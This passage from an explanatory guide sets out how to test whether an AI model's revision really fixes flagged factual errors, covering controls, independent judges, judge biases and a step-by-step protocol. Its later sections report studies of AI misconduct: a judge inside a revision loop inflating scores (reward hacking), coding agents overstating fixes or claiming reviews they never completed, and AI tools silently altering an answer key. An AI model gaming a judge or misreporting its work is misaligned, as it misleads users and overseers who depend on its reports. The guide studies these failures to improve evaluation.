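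A weakened claim can count as fixed and still mislead. "More than five years" is true, but a reader might guess six and probably wouldn't guess ten, so the table at the start lists the claim as "defensible" rather than correct. Some researchers may prefer to give partial credit. Half a point each for the deleted and weakened claims, for example, would make the score six out of ten. The weights are a matter of judgment, so readers need the counts as well as the score.

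### Controls

Even a careful count doesn't show why the errors disappeared. The model may have understood the flags, or it may have written a different article that happened to contain different errors. Five controls help to separate these explanations:

| Control | What the researcher does | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Re-generation baseline | Gives the model only the original request | The errors would have gone in any new attempt |
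| Revision without a flag | Gives it the draft and asks for a revision | Any request to revise would have worked as well |
| False flags | Flags true claims in the same wording | The model changes whatever a user flags |
| Repeated runs | Repeats the same revision several times | The result was luck |
| Later check | Tests the claims again after more editing | The fix disappears in a later version |

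Suppose a fresh article, written without the draft, repeats three of the ten false claims. Of the other seven facts, it gets four right, gets one wrong in a new way and leaves out two. If deletions count as fixes, six of the ten errors are gone, compared with seven in the revision. By this measure, giving the model the draft and flags helped very little. The fresh article may have more errors elsewhere, so the comparison should include all its claims.

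If the model revised the draft without any flags, fixed two of the false claims and made four true ones false, the flags would account for about five of the seven repairs but none of the new errors. Sabharwal and colleagues found a similar pattern in research reports, where advice increased the improvements but the first revision lost about as much without advice as with it.

For the false-flag control, the researcher could flag ten of the true claims in a separate copy of the draft. If the model rewrites nine of them, its changes to the ten false claims are poor evidence that it recognized those as errors. The share of these true claims that become false also gives *h*, the risk of harm from a mistaken flag.

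One run of one article can't establish a fix rate. If the ten false claims were a random sample of similar errors, fixing seven would be compatible with a true fix rate from about 40 to 89 percent. Similarly, the true break rate could be anywhere from 4 to 23 percent, given the measured rate of 10 percent. Repeating the revision shows how much the model's output varies, but testing whether the result holds for other subjects and kinds of error requires more articles.

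Checking can vary between runs too. The cardiology verifier caught only about 12 percent of the real errors it found in all three runs, and it caught more than half of them in just one run. If a researcher uses a model to check the revision, those checks need repeating as well.

A fix should be checked again after later revisions, because a model that rewrites the whole article can bring an old error back, as some of the research agents did when they undid earlier changes. A researcher could ask for a shorter introduction and a new conclusion, then look for the ten false claims again. This check should include summaries, captions and tables, where the old claim may never have been removed.

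### The verifier that guided the revision

Many systems revise their output until a built-in verifier passes it. A good final score from that verifier is therefore almost inevitable, so it is weak evidence that the errors were fixed.

Suppose half of a model's rewrites are false, and a verifier accepts every true rewrite and 20 percent of the false ones. Out of 100 rewrites, it accepts 50 true ones and 10 false ones and returns the other 40. If the model keeps rewriting at the same success rate until the verifier accepts everything, one in six of the final claims will be false (10 ÷ 60), but the verifier will report no errors. A second checker that also misses 20 percent of false claims would find most of these errors if its mistakes were unrelated to the verifier's, but none if it missed the same false claims.

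In the cardiology system, 85.2 to 95.1 percent of the correction loops, depending on the search method, ended with the verifier rejecting no claims. But the physician still found errors among the claims the verifier had accepted.

The clearest experiment on a judge inside a revision loop is in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), which tested essays rather than facts. It started with 23 college application essays written by people. For five rounds, one copy of a model acted as the judge, scoring each essay and giving feedback, and another copy rewrote it. The experiment was run with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The judge scored grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality from 1 to 10.

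Pan and colleagues also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays by the same rules. Three people read each version, and nobody read two versions of the same essay from the same series. The GPT-3.5 judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. After revision, the judge's scores were much higher than the readers' and stayed high in the last round even as the readers' scores fell. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

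A second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw one essay at a time and had no influence on the rewriting, gave scores close to the human ones, so the gap between the first judge's scores and the human scores wasn't simply due to using a language model as the scorer. The gap was clear when the first judge and the writer could see the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when they shared a longer history. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but there were too few essays to conclude that it had vanished.

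GPT-4's scores were inflated less, and human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds, so the effect may be even weaker in newer models. Essay quality is also partly a matter of taste, whereas you can check the date of the canal's opening against a source. But the experiment is good evidence that a judge can become less reliable by taking part in the revision, and a fresh session of the same model is at least a better judge than the session that wrote the feedback.

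### Choosing another judge

A judge outside the loop can still favor some answers for the wrong reasons. One is self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared models' rankings of their own medical answers with outside judges' rankings of the same answers. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the outside judges did and gave a similar advantage to answers from other models in its family. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias.

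Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, reached a different conclusion using a task in which models made selections instead of writing text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selections they were scoring. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

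The two results are compatible if judges respond to familiar ways of writing, because a medical answer has a style that a selection lacks. The medical experiment is the closer match for a revised article. Hiding the author is worthwhile but probably not enough, and a judge from another model family is a better choice. The word "revised" should also be hidden, given 2024 evidence that this label can change a judge's score.

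A model may score its own work highly because it is biased, because the work is good, or because the question is hard to judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for quality by comparing the judge's scores with trusted reference judgments. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than a similarly wrong answer from a comparable model. Suppose a judge accepts 30 percent of its own false corrections and 25 percent of another model's. Only five points of that 30 percent are self-preference, and the rest is a general failure to spot errors. Changing the judge to avoid self-preference would therefore not prevent most of these mistakes.

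Answer length may also bias judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers with extra words and measured whether judges preferred the longer version. Llama 3.3-70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) strongly preferred it, while Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12) slightly preferred the shorter one. When the longer answer was more complete, each of the five judges chose it in at least 88 percent of cases.

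*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that wordiness affected the verdicts of all five 2026 language models it tested as judges, although their bias toward an answer's position had almost disappeared. By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 of its judges, but it used only one set of questions and one way of measuring length. A researcher can't assume from these results that a particular judge is free of this bias.

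Asking a judge "Which version is better?" may lead it to reward length and style, but a model can add material without fixing an error, or fix an error by shortening the text. It is safer to give the judge one claim and a source and ask whether the source supports the claim. The researcher can then test the judge on revisions with known results, including rewordings, new errors and true claims that should pass.

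### What the model says it changed

After revising the canal article, the model might write, "I have corrected all ten errors and left everything else unchanged." Both claims would be false. Comparing the two versions would show every change in wording, but someone would still have to judge whether each one fixed an error.

There is little direct evidence on how often models misreport corrections to prose, but several studies have compared coding agents' reports with records of their work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim about the work in 162 (37 percent) of 435 reports from real conversations with developers. The reports covered many kinds of task, not just repairs.

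In one case, a user reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and stated that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent found the cause only after that. Its code discarded every instruction to the database because each began with a comment.

The researchers also analyzed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69 percent of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to deal with such a problem. The collection excludes false reports that nobody noticed, which may be more harmful.

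Asking a model to check its work again doesn't necessarily show whether a fix is real. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer tried the feature and immediately got an error about a missing database column.

A model may also claim to have checked more than it did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of documents or code and report how they had done it. Software recorded whether each agent had seen at least one distinctive line from every file. In 67.9 percent of runs, it hadn't. The table shows what six of the models reported in those incomplete runs:

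| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 31 | 8 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |

Across all 12 models, agents that left a review incomplete either reported it as complete or didn't mention the gap 80.4 percent of the time. Agents that falsely reported a full review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. These were reviews rather than revisions, but a statement such as "I rechecked every claim in the article" deserves similar caution.

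Developers' figures can look much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the share of training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a shared set of tasks, this was 0.59 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18 percent for Mythos 5.1. The automated check flagged only clear contradictions, whereas Yang and colleagues examined individual claims by hand and also counted unsupported ones. The figures suggest that newer Claude models make fewer clearly false reports, but they don't show that 99.8 percent of the reports are accurate.

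A model's admission that some errors remain is more believable than a claim that none do. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build other agents. All nine unsupported reports in the study were claims of completion, while none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion contradicted the record. Qwen3.6 made one of the unsupported claims when it described its research agent as validated, with all citations resolving, one round after a judge had found no matching citations.

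A thoughtful explanation of a mistake is weaker evidence that a fix is real. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models matched three handwritten answers to the writers' ages and were then told the correct ages. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more than the others, but was the least accurate when it had no hints about the source of the answers. The study can't show whether such insight helps a model correct itself, because it used only three answers and the models had no second attempt after explaining.

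Models can check reports, but they need clear instructions and access to the record. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 59.7 percent of them. A version guided by their categories of false reports found 87.0 percent and raised fewer false alarms. The team developed the categories and also labeled the claims, which may have helped the guided version.

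### A short protocol

1. Save the draft and list its claims. Mark each one true, false or uncertain using a reliable source, and record which ones are flagged.
2. Protect this answer key from the model and any AI tools used in the analysis. Lee found that such tools had silently altered an answer key. Masimov and colleagues recorded a digital fingerprint of every file, which makes later changes detectable.
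3. Run the revision several times. On the same draft, run the versions with no flags and with false flags, and have the model write fresh articles from the original request.
4. Match the old claims to the new text by subject. List new claims and any that don't match.
5. For each flagged claim, decide whether the new text still makes it, then check whatever replaced it against the source. Record whether the model corrected, deleted, weakened, reworded, replaced or kept it.
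6. Check the claims that nobody flagged, including unchanged sentences whose meaning depends on a changed one.
7. Use a judge that took no part in the revision, and hide the author and version. Have people read the disputed claims and a random sample of the rest.
8. Compare the model's account of its changes with the two versions.
9. Report the number of errors before and after, each outcome for the flagged claims, the true claims spoiled and the results of the controls. For the canal article, the main result is "10 errors before, 7 after", not "10 of 10 flags resolved".
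10. Check the flagged claims again after later edits and before publication.
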